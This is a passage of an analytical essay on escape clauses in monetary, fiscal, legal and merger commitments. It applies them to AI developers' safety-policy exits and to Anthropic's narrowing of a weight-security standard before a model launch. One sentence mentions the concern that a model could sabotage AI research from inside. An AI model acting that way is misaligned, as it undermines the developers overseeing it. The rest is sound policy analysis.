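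Outsiders can compare the forecasts in these letters with what happened. On April 30, 2026, Bailey (2026) explained that inflation had reached 3.3% in March mainly because conflict in the Middle East had raised the price of oil. He reported that petrol had gone from 130 pence a litre to about 157, and that services inflation was also high, at 4.5%. The Bank kept its interest rate at 3.75%. Bailey forecast that inflation would average 3.1% in the second quarter and 3.3% in the third. Inflation in August was 3.1%, a little below the third-quarter forecast. Readers can't tell from the letter alone whether holding the rate was right.

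The chancellor is a poor judge of that. In the theory, the elected government is most tempted by looser policy, and a chancellor who attacked the Bank's decision would also be accused of threatening its independence. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023) argued that Parliament should therefore scrutinise the Bank more closely, including a full review every five years. It attributed the high inflation after 2021 partly to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, but also to mistakes in monetary policy and too much reliance on inadequate forecasting models. A duty to explain offers little protection against such mistakes if the people writing the explanation share them.

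In 2012, after nine letters in about two years, the Bank examined expectations and found that the public and markets still believed it would bring inflation back to target, which suggests the letters had not damaged its credibility. The Bank was assessing itself, but ForexLive's *BOE Gilt Auction Maturities Key In How QE Drives Down Yields* reports that it also looked for a belief that it had grown more tolerant of misses, and found that this belief had receded slightly.

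The later episode looks worse. Before the pandemic, the share of people in a regular survey who were satisfied with how the Bank sets interest rates to control inflation exceeded the share dissatisfied by about 30 points. By August 2023 the dissatisfied were ahead by 21 points, the worst result on record. But the survey measures approval of the Bank's work, not belief in its target, and people may be angry about two years of high prices and still expect inflation to fall. Nor can its results be used to separate the effect of the letters from the effect of the inflation that required them.

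### The Federal Reserve rewrites its rule

The US Federal Reserve changed its rule in response to a different problem. For most of the 2010s inflation had been slightly below its 2% target, and officials worried that people would expect this to continue. In August 2020 the Fed announced that after such periods it would probably aim for inflation "moderately above 2 percent for some time". It also said it would respond to shortfalls of employment from its maximum level rather than to deviations in either direction.

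The Fed didn't define "moderately" or "some time", and it gave no formula for the average. Inflation passed 2% in the spring of 2021, as the new strategy intended. By the middle of 2022 it was about 7% on the Fed's preferred measure, plainly more than the strategy called for. At some point in between, the Fed began to miss its rule, but without a numerical limit outsiders couldn't tell when. The Fed first raised interest rates in March 2022.

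In August 2025 the Fed dropped the plan to make up for past low inflation and removed the language about employment shortfalls. Its chair, Jerome Powell, acknowledged that the inflation of those years had been neither intentional nor moderate. How much the 2020 strategy contributed is hard to judge, because other central banks without such a strategy were also slow to raise rates.

The timing of the revision is easier to defend. The Fed had said in 2020 that it would review its strategy about every five years, so the 2025 change came on schedule. A scheduled review can still produce a self-serving change, but relaxing the rule in mid-2021, just as inflation rose, would have looked more suspicious.

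### Exceptions that governments grant themselves

Limits on government borrowing are a harder test of escape clauses, because the people bound by the limit usually also decide on the exceptions. They are also tempted to borrow, because voters enjoy the spending now and later governments repay the debt.

European Union rules set reference limits of 3% of GDP for a government's annual deficit and 60% for its debt. In March 2020 the European Commission and the member governments activated the **general escape clause**, which allows temporary departures from the rules in a severe downturn across the euro area or the whole EU. Few people disputed that the pandemic qualified. The euro area had regained its earlier level of output by the end of 2021, but the clause stayed in force until the end of 2023. The Commission justified the extension by citing the war in Ukraine and high energy prices, which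 were real shocks but different from the one that had triggered the clause.

EU governments adopted new fiscal rules in April 2024 rather than returning to exactly the same ones, and that July they opened deficit procedures against seven countries. The new rules limit each use of the general escape clause to a year, with extensions of up to a year at a time, so continuing an exception now requires a new decision.

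There is also a **national escape clause** for exceptional circumstances outside a government's control. In March 2025 the Commission invited countries to use it for defence. Each could exceed its spending path by up to 1.5% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028. Governments collectively approved this for fifteen countries in July and for Germany in October. Governments can't control Russia's behaviour, though they do choose the size of their own armies. The need for more defence spending will probably outlast the clause. For example, soldiers hired in 2026 will still need to be paid in 2029. Returning to the original spending paths will require cuts elsewhere or higher taxes, and nobody can yet know whether governments will accept them.

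Germany's constitution contains a stricter exception. Its "debt brake" limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy) to 0.35% of GDP. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can lift the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency beyond the state's control, but must adopt a repayment plan. Members of the opposition can then ask the Federal Constitutional Court to review the decision.

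The German government moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing authority into a climate fund. On November 15, 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer for three reasons. The government had not adequately shown how the spending was connected to the pandemic. It wanted to declare an emergency in one year and use the borrowing in later ones. And the Bundestag had passed the budget change for 2021 after that year was over. The court also held that lawmakers must justify the connection more carefully as more time passes after an emergency.

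This case is the closest here to the verified exception described earlier. The court asked whether the emergency explained the borrowing, not whether climate spending was a good idea. It also had the power to refuse.

The court's refusal didn't remove the pressure to borrow. Late in 2023 the Bundestag declared another emergency, for the year that was ending, to cover money the government had already borrowed. A dispute about borrowing then helped bring down the governing coalition in November 2024. In March 2025 two-thirds majorities in both houses amended the constitution to exempt most defence spending above 1% of GDP and to allow a separate €500 billion infrastructure fund. Because the court had blocked the easy way around the rule, politicians had to change it openly and with opposition votes. Whether this was a success depends on whether the rule was meant to limit debt or to stop governments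 from exceeding the limit without wide agreement.

### What went with a return

| Exception | Who could confirm the trigger | What limited its length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British suspension of gold, 1797 | Anyone | Nothing until Parliament set dates in 1819 | Return at the old price in 1821 |
| US greenbacks, 1862 | Anyone | Nothing until Congress set a date in 1875 | Return at the old price in 1879 |
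| Czech tax exemption | Anyone, approximately | A tax change drops out of annual inflation after a year | No lasting change to the target |
| British open letters, 2021 | Statistics office | A new letter every three months | Inflation near target in 2024, above it again in 2025 |
| EU general clause, 2020 | Commission and governments | No fixed limit | New rules before enforcement resumed |
| German pandemic borrowing | Bundestag, then the court | One budget year at a time | Court enforced the limit; constitution amended in 2025 |

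The clearest common feature of the returns to the original commitment is that the target was fixed in advance. Britain and the United States had a specific gold price to return to, and the Bank of England kept its 2% target throughout the years of high inflation. The Fed's 2020 strategy and the EU's clause left more room to argue about what a return would mean.

A visible trigger seems to do less than one might expect to bring a government back to its rule. Everyone agreed that Britain was at war in 1797 and that Europe had a pandemic in 2020, but in both cases the exception continued for years after the emergency had ended. A visible trigger helps stop a government from leaving a rule without good reason. For the government to return, someone has to set a date or require it to justify each extension. In both gold cases the final return followed a law that set a date, although the governments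 may have set dates only once they were already willing to return.

These cases don't establish that a particular clause caused a return. Britain and the American Union won their wars, and a victorious government can more easily afford to repay in gold. Holders of Confederate money got nothing. Countries also choose their own clauses, so a state that already has strong courts or a public that hates inflation may both write better exceptions and return from them more reliably. Many shocks also fade by themselves. Inflation in the United States and the euro area also peaked in 2022 and then fell sharply, although neither the Federal Reserve nor the European Central Bank had to write a letter.

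## Binding one's future self in law: Ulysses contracts and their limits

Most of these governments kept the power to decide when an exception would end. Ulysses gave that power to the crew who tied him to the mast. He told them to ignore his later orders and blocked their ears with wax. The philosopher Jon Elster made the story the standard image of self-binding in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. The business school SKEMA's *Ulysses Bound to His Mast* summarises the argument that people are not perfectly rational but can recognise their own irrationality and plan around it.

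A man who ties himself to a mast can usually untie himself, so Ulysses's plan depends on a crew who hold the ropes and have instructions to disobey him later. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Both orders come from their captain, and in most organisations the more recent order takes precedence.

*Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1982), starts from a scene in an early film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has taken Captain Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith sears the stump with a hot iron. Ahab understands what they are doing and begs them to stop. They carry on, and he shows no sign of resenting it afterwards.

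Schelling first thought Ahab's case was easy, then began to doubt it. Someone who says he would want the sailors to hold him down can easily be brave, because he isn't about to be burned. People who write about staying in bed have a similar bias, because they are awake when they write. Schelling had no way to weigh one Ahab's pain against the other's life, so he concluded that he was taking sides between them.

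Usually only one of a person's two conflicting selves plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which thinks only about the present episode. Elster took this as a reason to treat the planner as the authentic self. This reasoning works fairly well for a smoker but is less helpful for a company, where the people who want to launch a product also plan years ahead.

In Schelling's examples, a person's preferences change, as when a smoker wants different things in the morning and the evening. The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example wants the same thing throughout and breaks its promise only because settlers have already built their houses. A policymaker can therefore break a promise while thinking clearly, which makes it harder to justify ignoring what the policymaker says later.

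### Asking doctors to overrule a refusal

Psychiatry has the closest modern equivalent of Ulysses's order. In a self-binding directive, a patient agrees in advance to involuntary admission or treatment during a future crisis, and cannot revoke the agreement during that crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* uses these two features to distinguish the directive from a joint crisis plan, which a patient also writes with her treatment team.

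The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. A woman with bipolar disorder, for example, might have manias that begin with several sleepless nights and a burst of spending. She can write a directive if she is at least 16 and has mental capacity, meaning roughly that she can make treatment decisions based on her own values. An independent physician must assess her capacity before she writes the document with the professional who treats her. According to Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, the directive must describe the circumstances that call for treatment, the treatment she wants, how long it may last and when it must stop. She also names a contact person and sets a date when the directive expires.

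If the sleepless nights return and she refuses help, her doctors cannot act on the directive alone. A second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case, and a judge decides whether to authorise treatment. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025), she must meet the same conditions to cancel or amend the directive as she did to make it. She can therefore change it while she is well, but not during a manic episode.

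Court authorisation can take more than four weeks, and someone in a manic episode can spend her savings much faster than that. The Dutch government's *Memorie van toelichting*, the explanatory memorandum to a draft bill, proposes a shorter court procedure and temporary compulsory care before the judge has ruled. It also calls a capacity test a snapshot, since capacity can come and go.

Washington State relies more on the patient's choice at the time of signing. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023), she must state whether she wants to be able to revoke the directive while incapacitated. She signs in front of a notary or two witnesses who know her. Her relatives, romantic partners, the clinicians treating her and anyone who would profit from her treatment cannot be witnesses.

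When a patient refuses the admission she consented to in her directive, two clinicians can find her incapacitated, meaning she cannot understand the proposed treatment and its alternatives or cannot communicate a decision. At least one of them must examine her in person, and she can ask for a court to decide instead. The Washington State Legislature's *Determination of capacity* (2018) gave the clinicians 48 hours to decide, during which they could not treat her unless she agreed or another law allowed it. To admit her over her objection, the hospital also needs the consent of the agent she appointed and a written medical finding that she needs evaluation or treatment, according to a summary of the law, *Refusal of admission to inpatient treatment*. The hospital can hold her under the directive for at most 14 days in any 21-day period.

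However, if the patient asks to leave and also does something to show that she means it, Washington law requires the hospital to discharge her. Staff may not restrain her in any way to prevent it, though they can still seek to detain her under the ordinary commitment law. A patient in Washington can therefore use a Ulysses contract to have staff disregard a mere request to leave, but not to have them restrain her.

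German law lets patients refuse treatments in advance, and doctors must respect the refusal, but patients cannot authorise involuntary treatment under conditions they have set themselves.

Even the Dutch directive gets much of its force from a finding that the patient's judgement has failed. Patients want these directives because they allow early treatment, but at the first warning signs it is hard to tell whether someone has lost capacity, and Scholten and colleagues hold that doctors may not override a patient who still has it. Drafting alone cannot solve this problem. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* concerns the hardest case, where the patient is probably still legally competent when the contract takes effect. If so, her present refusal has as much legal standing as her earlier consent.

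### What patients want and what the trials measured

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports on a British survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder. Asked whether a self-binding statement was a good idea, 719 (77%) said yes, 13% were undecided and 10% said no. Of the 565 people who gave usable reasons, 463 were in favour, and 89% of those said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote that doctors should act on her "well views and opinions".

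People who had experienced compulsion were not noticeably more opposed. About 36% of the supporters had been detained at least once, compared with 25% of the opponents. However, 26 of the 65 opponents said their thinking when unwell was valid, and the supporters' answers do not resolve their objection. The respondents were also self-selected. The charity Bipolar UK sent the survey to 20,134 people, and only 5.6% completed it or a parallel version for carers.

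Very few people make a binding directive even where the law provides for one, and compulsory care under a directive is rare, according to Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023). They interviewed seven Dutch patients who had made directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. One patient valued hers because her episodes never became dangerous enough to meet the usual standard for admission. The policy expert said that simply having a directive gave some patients the peace of mind to continue treatment outside hospital. The researchers found the patients through the professionals who treated them, so they probably heard from people whose directives had worked.

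Two English trials tested joint crisis plans, which don't bind anyone in this sense. The patient and the clinical team agree on what should happen in a crisis, but the patient can still refuse, and doctors can depart from the plan. In a trial published in 2004, Claire Henderson and colleagues randomly assigned 160 people in southern England to receive a plan or not. Over 15 months, 13% of those with a plan were compulsorily admitted or treated, compared with 27% of the others. Each group had only 80 people, so this large difference came down to 11 patients.

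Graham Thornicroft and colleagues ran a much larger trial, published in 2013, with 569 patients and 64 community teams. Over 18 months, doctors compulsorily admitted 18% of those with plans and 20% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Relations between patients and staff improved somewhat. The researchers found that many clinicians had not taken the planning meetings very seriously, so the results may reflect ordinary practice more than what a well-made plan could do.

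Neither trial shows whether self-binding works. Both counted compulsory treatment as a failure, but a patient who signs a self-binding directive requests it in advance, so a rise in early compulsory admissions might mean that the directives were working. The evidence shows that many patients want to bind themselves, but it is less clear whether a written plan changes what happens in a crisis. Scholten and colleagues cite research in which psychiatric advance directives significantly reduced involuntary admissions, but the larger of the two trials discussed here found no clear effect.

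### Promises that their makers can undo

Outside psychiatry, the law gives people even less help in binding themselves. Schelling pointed out that someone who checks into a weight-loss resort cannot legally authorise the management to keep him there. He can agree to pay no fee if he leaves early, but he cannot sue the resort for letting him go. He also cannot write a will that he is unable to change.

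Schelling took the word *vow* from the legal scholar Charles Fried to describe a promise that a person makes only to himself. A vow has no legal force because a promise needs a second person, who can either hold the promiser to it or release him. Someone who makes a promise only to himself can release himself whenever he likes. He can avoid this problem by committing to someone who has their own reason to enforce the promise. For example, a young man who wants discipline can join the army, which will enforce his enlistment because it needs soldiers, even if he later stops wanting discipline.

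A promise to another person isn't permanent either, since both parties can agree to drop it. In *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court wrote, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." He applied this even to a clause that forbids changes, which the parties can change like any other. New York and England have since given more effect to clauses that require changes to be in writing, but two parties who both want to escape their contract can still sign a new one.

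Legislatures face a similar limit. A parliament can usually repeal any law an earlier parliament passed, even one that claims to be permanent, because otherwise the voters of one decade could govern those of the next. The main exceptions involve outsiders who have relied on what the state did. Georgia's legislature sold a vast area of land in 1795 after widespread bribery, and a new legislature cancelled the sale the next year. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the US Supreme Court agreed that one legislature cannot restrict the next, but held that Georgia couldn't take back land that innocent buyers had since acquired.

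A more recent case left the legislature free to change the law but made the government pay for doing so. In the 1980s, American regulators promised favourable accounting rules to investors who took over failing savings banks. Congress changed the rules in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, although the new law stood. This resembles the inflation model's override with a fixed penalty, except that the size of the payment depended on the other parties' losses.

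Schelling thought it worth exploring whether the law should enforce some vows, but he worried that the self that wants to drink might act first and protect its power to do so. He also worried that an employer or a judge might demand a "voluntary" restriction as a condition of a job or probation. New information could also undermine the reason for a vow. A man who has arranged to forfeit money if he smokes might later discover that he is terminally ill, or that he is immune to the harm. He would need a way out that he could not also use simply because he wanted a cigarette.

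Schelling's most practical suggestion was that when a person held at his own earlier request screams to get out, an official should check why. If he only wants cigarettes, the official certifies that the contract is working and everyone can ignore the screams. This check, like Halac and Yared's audit, examines the reason for leaving, and the official does not have to decide which self is the real one.

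### The exits in a merger agreement

Lawyers regularly write such exits into company merger agreements. Months can pass between signing a merger agreement and completing the merger, because shareholders have to vote and regulators have to approve. During that time a better offer may arrive or the business may deteriorate, and either side may regret signing.

The seller's usual exit is the *fiduciary out*, named after the directors' fiduciary duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. If another buyer makes a better unsolicited offer, the directors can withdraw their support for the first deal and often end it. They usually have to tell the first buyer, give it a few days to match the offer, and pay it a termination fee, commonly around 3% of the price. The fee compensates the first buyer and discourages the seller from changing its mind for trivial reasons. Courts worry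 about fees large enough to deter better offers.

*Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003) tested whether a board could do without this exit. NCS was close to insolvency and had spent about two years looking for a rescuer. Genesis Health Ventures offered to buy it but insisted on certainty, having lost an earlier deal to Omnicare. The NCS board promised to put the merger to a shareholder vote whatever happened, and two shareholders who together controlled most of the votes promised to vote yes. The agreement had no fiduciary out. Omnicare then offered more than twice as much for the shares. The NCS directors now wanted Omnicare's offer, but their promise and the two shareholders' promises already ensured that the Genesis merger would be approved.

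The Delaware Supreme Court voted three to two not to enforce the arrangement. The majority held that directors could not contract away their continuing duty to shareholders. The dissenting judges replied that Genesis had been paying for certainty. Without the locked deal, Genesis might not have made an offer, and without that offer Omnicare might never have bid so much.

The case is an example of time inconsistency. Before signing, NCS was better off if it could bind itself to the deal, but after Omnicare's offer, its shareholders were better off if the court released it. The ruling helped those shareholders but made it harder for later desperate sellers to promise certainty, and later Delaware judges have read it narrowly. Companies can still bind themselves in other ways. For example, a company can sign a ten-year lease with no fiduciary out, and it must pay the landlord even if its directors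 regret the lease.

Buyers have a different exit, the *material adverse effect* clause, which lets them withdraw if the target's business suffers serious harm before completion. The clause normally excludes causes such as a recession or a new law, unless they hit the target unusually hard, so the buyer bears general risks and the seller bears those specific to the target. This division of risk resembles New Zealand's inflation agreement, which excused the central bank for shocks to trade prices but not for wage claims.

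For years, Delaware judges did not let any buyer use a material adverse effect clause to escape a merger. Tyson Foods tried to abandon its purchase of the meatpacker IBP in 2001 after a very bad quarter. The judge thought Tyson mostly regretted the price, and ordered it to complete the deal. A short slump wasn't enough, because a company making a long-term purchase should care about long-term earnings.

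*Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) had a different result. In April 2017 the German healthcare group Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's revenue fell by 25% that year and its operating profit became a loss, largely because new competitors had entered the markets for its main products. Anonymous letters also alleged problems with Akorn's laboratory data. Outside experts sent in by Fresenius found serious failures. Fresenius ended the agreement in April 2018, and Akorn sued.

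After a July trial, the court ruled for Fresenius on October 1. It found that the decline was specific to Akorn and likely to last, and that the data problems alone would reduce the company's value by about $900 million, or roughly a fifth. Delaware's highest court agreed in December.

Fresenius had probably come to regret the price, as Tyson had, but unlike Tyson it could prove the kind of harm the clause described. The judge didn't have to find that Fresenius's motives were pure, and he put the burden of proof on the party that wanted to leave the deal. He decided within six months of the termination, which is fast for a court but slow compared with the time between AI releases.

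### Binding oneself and binding other people

Schelling's smoker and Elster's Ulysses each bind only themselves. Some political theorists have used the same idea of self-binding to reconcile democracy with constitutional rights. Stephen Holmes, for example, argued that when a constitution stops a majority from doing something, the people are restraining themselves, as Ulysses did.

In the late 1990s, Jeremy Waldron rejected the comparison between constitutional limits and Ulysses contracts. A drinker who gives a friend his car keys knows that alcohol will damage his judgement, but voters who want to change an old constitutional rule may be thinking clearly. They may have thought about the question harder than the people who wrote the rule, and disagree with them. Waldron imagined a believer who settles on one view of God, locks up her theological books and gives a friend the key, telling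 him never to return it. Later she has new doubts and asks for the books. If the friend refuses, he is taking one side in an argument, and it is hard to see him as protecting her from weakness.

Waldron's second objection was that a court, unlike the ropes on Ulysses's ship, makes decisions. When it applies a broadly worded right, it has to decide what the right means, often by a divided vote. The people have therefore handed the decision to the court instead of holding themselves to one they had already made.

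A constitution also needs a substitute for Ulysses's ropes. The puzzle in *Parchment and Politics* is why a popular president would obey constitutional limits that block what he and most of the country want. Ulysses had sailors who could physically hold him, but the people who would have to restrain a president are under his command.

Elster came to doubt the comparison. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his later book, *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits his change of mind to the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that nobody in politics wants to bind himself, "only to bind others". Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He added that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

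An example in the same book, taken from Spinoza, supports Seip better than it supports Spinoza. Spinoza praised the Persians because even their kings could not repeal an established law, and cited the sixth chapter of Daniel. In that story, jealous officials persuade King Darius to ban all prayers except those addressed to him, knowing that Daniel will pray to God anyway. When they bring Daniel to him, the king regrets the law but can't repeal it, and he has Daniel thrown to the lions. The officials used the king's inability to repeal his own law to bind somebody else.

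### Applying this to a company

Suppose the developer with the biology threshold made its promise in a quiet year and now wants to release a model that crosses the threshold. Making the promise in a quiet year doesn't clearly give the earlier decision more authority. The company made it when keeping it required no sacrifice, much as Schelling imagined the hot iron from a comfortable chair, and only the later management knows what a pause would involve.

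The people may also have changed. A patient who writes a directive binds herself, but a board that writes a permanent policy binds later directors, employees and investors, some of whom never agreed to it. Seip's remark also applies outside the company. When legislators copy a developer's policy into law, the developer has helped to bind its rivals, which may be good for the public but isn't self-restraint.

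The earlier promise has a better claim to authority if other people acted on it. Researchers took jobs because of it, and legislators may have held off regulating the industry. *Fletcher* and *Winstar* protected people in roughly this position, and Waldron's objection has less force here because the question includes what the company owes to people who relied on its promise, as well as what the company now believes.

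But those people usually can't enforce the promise. A policy that a company publishes and can rewrite alone is close to a vow, even if employees feel bound by it. Boards and trusts can hold the company to its policy, as the crew held Ulysses to the mast, but only if the policy lets them refuse a change, not just hear about it. Under the Dutch rule, a patient must meet the original conditions to cancel her directive. A similar rule for companies would add little if the only original condition was a vote of the same board that would vote to cancel the policy.

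A contract with an outsider would help only if the outsider had no reason to release the company and had its own reason to enforce the promise, as the army does with its recruits. If a developer promised to pause in a contract with a supplier that earns money from every launch, the supplier would probably agree to cancel the contract.

The hardest comparison is between the developer's later judgement and the patient's. Doctors can assess whether a patient understands her treatment, but there is no similar assessment for a board. Its members may be under great commercial pressure and also know far more than when they made the promise. As in the earlier example, they might have found a real fault in the test only because they were looking for a reason to launch. Neither "impaired" nor "better informed" fully describes a judgement shaped by both new knowledge and a wish to launch.

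The *Akorn* court avoided this problem by asking whether the harm met the terms of the clause. It could do this because the clause was in a contract, Fresenius had a right to inspect Akorn's records, and Akorn, with billions of dollars at stake, had reason to contest every claim. When a developer announces that its model no longer meets a threshold, few outsiders have access to the evidence, and those who do can seldom sue the developer.

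## The exits written into AI developers' policies

The *Akorn* judge could compare Fresenius's claim with a clause that both companies had signed. AI developers have also written exits into their policies, but each developer drafted its own alone, and nearly every exit depends on what another developer does.

The oldest wording for an exit clause is also the most demanding. METR suggested it in 2023 for developers drafting threshold commitments, and the Carnegie Endowment primer reprints it in a note. A developer may continue past its own limit if it has strong reason to think that others are moving ahead with comparably dangerous models and it has exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It must then ask the US government for input and work with the authorities on immediate limits to scaling that would bind everyone, including itself. It must also tell its employees, its board and state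 authorities "that our scaling was no longer safe", and accept that it is accountable for continuing.

This admission could serve the same purpose as the fixed penalty in Flood and Isard's scheme. It gives staff a reason to resign and gives regulators and future plaintiffs a statement to quote, so a company would be unlikely to make it just to launch a month earlier. Outsiders also learn from it that the danger has risen and that the company is proceeding anyway. If the company revised its threshold instead, they would be left thinking that there was less danger than they had supposed.

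Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer gives a much shorter version, in which a developer might stop adhering to its commitments if someone who isn't adhering to them is "close to building more capable models than ours". Karnofsky offered this as the gist and sent readers to METR for the detail, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished clause. Still, a company that copied it could drop its commitments very easily. The clause would apply even if the rival's model weren't dangerous, and the company wouldn't have to try anything else first or admit anything afterwards. Because the leading developers are so close in capability, some rival would nearly always qualify. Karnofsky hoped the situation was not imminent, because the few companies likely to build the next generation of models had all shown interest in such commitments.

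### What the companies wrote

Anthropic's first policy had one narrow exit, which applied only in an imminent global catastrophe where AI would help in the defence. In the same policy, Anthropic rejected the argument that other developers' risks could excuse its own.

In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic accepted that argument in a footnote. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not list this new exit among the notable changes in its changelog.

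Karnofsky, who was at Anthropic by the 2026 rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That describes the 2024 footnote fairly but fits the 2023 text less well, because a rival can easily ignore a safety policy without causing a global catastrophe.

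OpenAI added a competitor exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework sorts dangerous abilities into "High", which significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical", which create new kinds of risk. If another developer produces a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done so and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that comparison. This second version of the framework was still current in December 2025, when METR compared the industry's policies.

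Google DeepMind's exits are looser. Under its 2024 framework, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. The company could so meet this commitment by running more precise tests while continuing deployment and development. In February 2025 it added that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The framework had reached version 3.0 by December 2025, and METR counts that version among the policies with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

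The newest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, no longer has a strict unilateral requirement, so Anthropic doesn't need an exception. The policy still has a procedure for arguing that Anthropic's models add little to a high level of risk across the industry. If Anthropic makes this argument, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

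| Exit | Trigger | Who decides | What the developer must disclose | Safeguards that remain | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Others proceed with comparably dangerous models, and other remedies have failed | Developer, with US government input | That its scaling is no longer safe | No minimum | None |
| Karnofsky's summary, 2024 | A developer outside the commitments nears more capable models | Not stated | Nothing | No minimum | None |
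| RSP 1.0, 2023 | Reckless scaling threatens imminent catastrophe | Anthropic, consulting governments | Its case, as far as possible | No minimum | None |
| RSP 2.0 to 2.2, 2024–25 | Another developer passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Not stated | The overall risk, including its own | No minimum | None |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The adjustment, with supporting information | Stricter than the other developer's | None |
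| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others don't adopt similar protocols | Not stated | Nothing | No minimum | None |
| RSP 3.4, 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic argues that it adds little | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust too if the argument plays a major role | The comparison with rivals and the reasons for proceeding | No minimum | Anthropic must argue the case again in its next Risk Report, within six months |

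Six of the seven exits have no end date, although the gold standard cases suggest that one matters. Anthropic's six-monthly report is closer to the Bank of England's repeated letters than to a deadline. No developer lets an outsider decide whether the trigger has occurred.

A developer can also write an exit into the definition of its threshold, as Meta did by measuring danger against what is already available. OpenAI and Google DeepMind ruled this out for biological weapons by using fixed baselines. As quoted by METR, OpenAI's threshold measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's measures extra harm against a world without generative AI. A rival's release in 2026 can't change either baseline, so a company that wants to respond to it has to do so openly, by invoking its exception or changing the policy.

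### Changing the policy instead

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its third level of security, which protects a model's weights against theft by some attackers but not all. A footnote had excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly employees working for a capable foreign government. Version 2.2 of the policy extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders, and to all sophisticated insiders whether or not they worked for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and put the third level into effect for the first time.

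Anthropic reasoned in the changelog that the biological danger at this level comes from many people using a model without its safeguards, and that a jailbreak anyone can copy is a more likely cause than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the danger. The other threshold tied to this level concerned automated AI research, where the company was mostly worried about a model sabotaging work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

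This reasoning is plausible, though one disloyal employee could sell the weights to someone who publishes them, and then large numbers of people would have the model. The timing is more questionable because the standard was about to apply. In October 2024, Anthropic had revised the list of attackers that the standard covered, and when it gave its reasons seven months later, it cited no test result or event since then. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic could have met the old version by May 22, so they can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding a delay.

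If Anthropic had used an exception modelled on METR's, it would have had to announce that it was launching even though it could not yet stop a determined employee from taking the weights. It would also have needed a dangerous rival to justify the launch. Amending the policy required no trigger or admission, and the change was permanent. Apart from getting the usual approvals, the company only had to publish the new text with a record of the change. That requirement is useful, because without it nobody could examine the May footnote, but it penalizes the company much less than a public admission would.

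A developer with two exits will tend to use the easier one. In the inflation example, an override cost of 6 made the bank keep its rule in ordinary years. If the bank could also rewrite the rule at a cost of 0.5, it would depart from the rule every year. Strict terms for a declared exception can do harm if amendment stays easy, because they push developers towards amendment, from which outsiders learn less.

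### When the trigger is a rival's decision

New Zealand's inflation agreement had an exception for livestock disease, which had no effect on whether animals fell ill. But an AI developer's exception for competitors' actions depends on a decision by people who have probably read the clause and may be partly responding to it.

It is also much harder to observe than a crop failure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote in June 2026 that developers can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos. They called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", since whoever continues while others pause could take the lead (quoted in Quartz, 2026). They concluded that a credible slowdown needs several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others.

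A small example shows how these problems interact. Two developers each decide whether to hold back a dangerous model or proceed with it. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

| | Rival holds | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 3 | 0 |
| **Proceed** | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds. Holding is worth 3p on average, and proceeding is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding pays when

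3p ≥ 1 + p

so p must be at least ½. If each developer puts the chance at 55%, both hold. If each puts it at 45%, both proceed, although each would have been better off if both had held. In either case events bear out the expectation that caused them, as with devaluations in Obstfeld's exchange-rate model.

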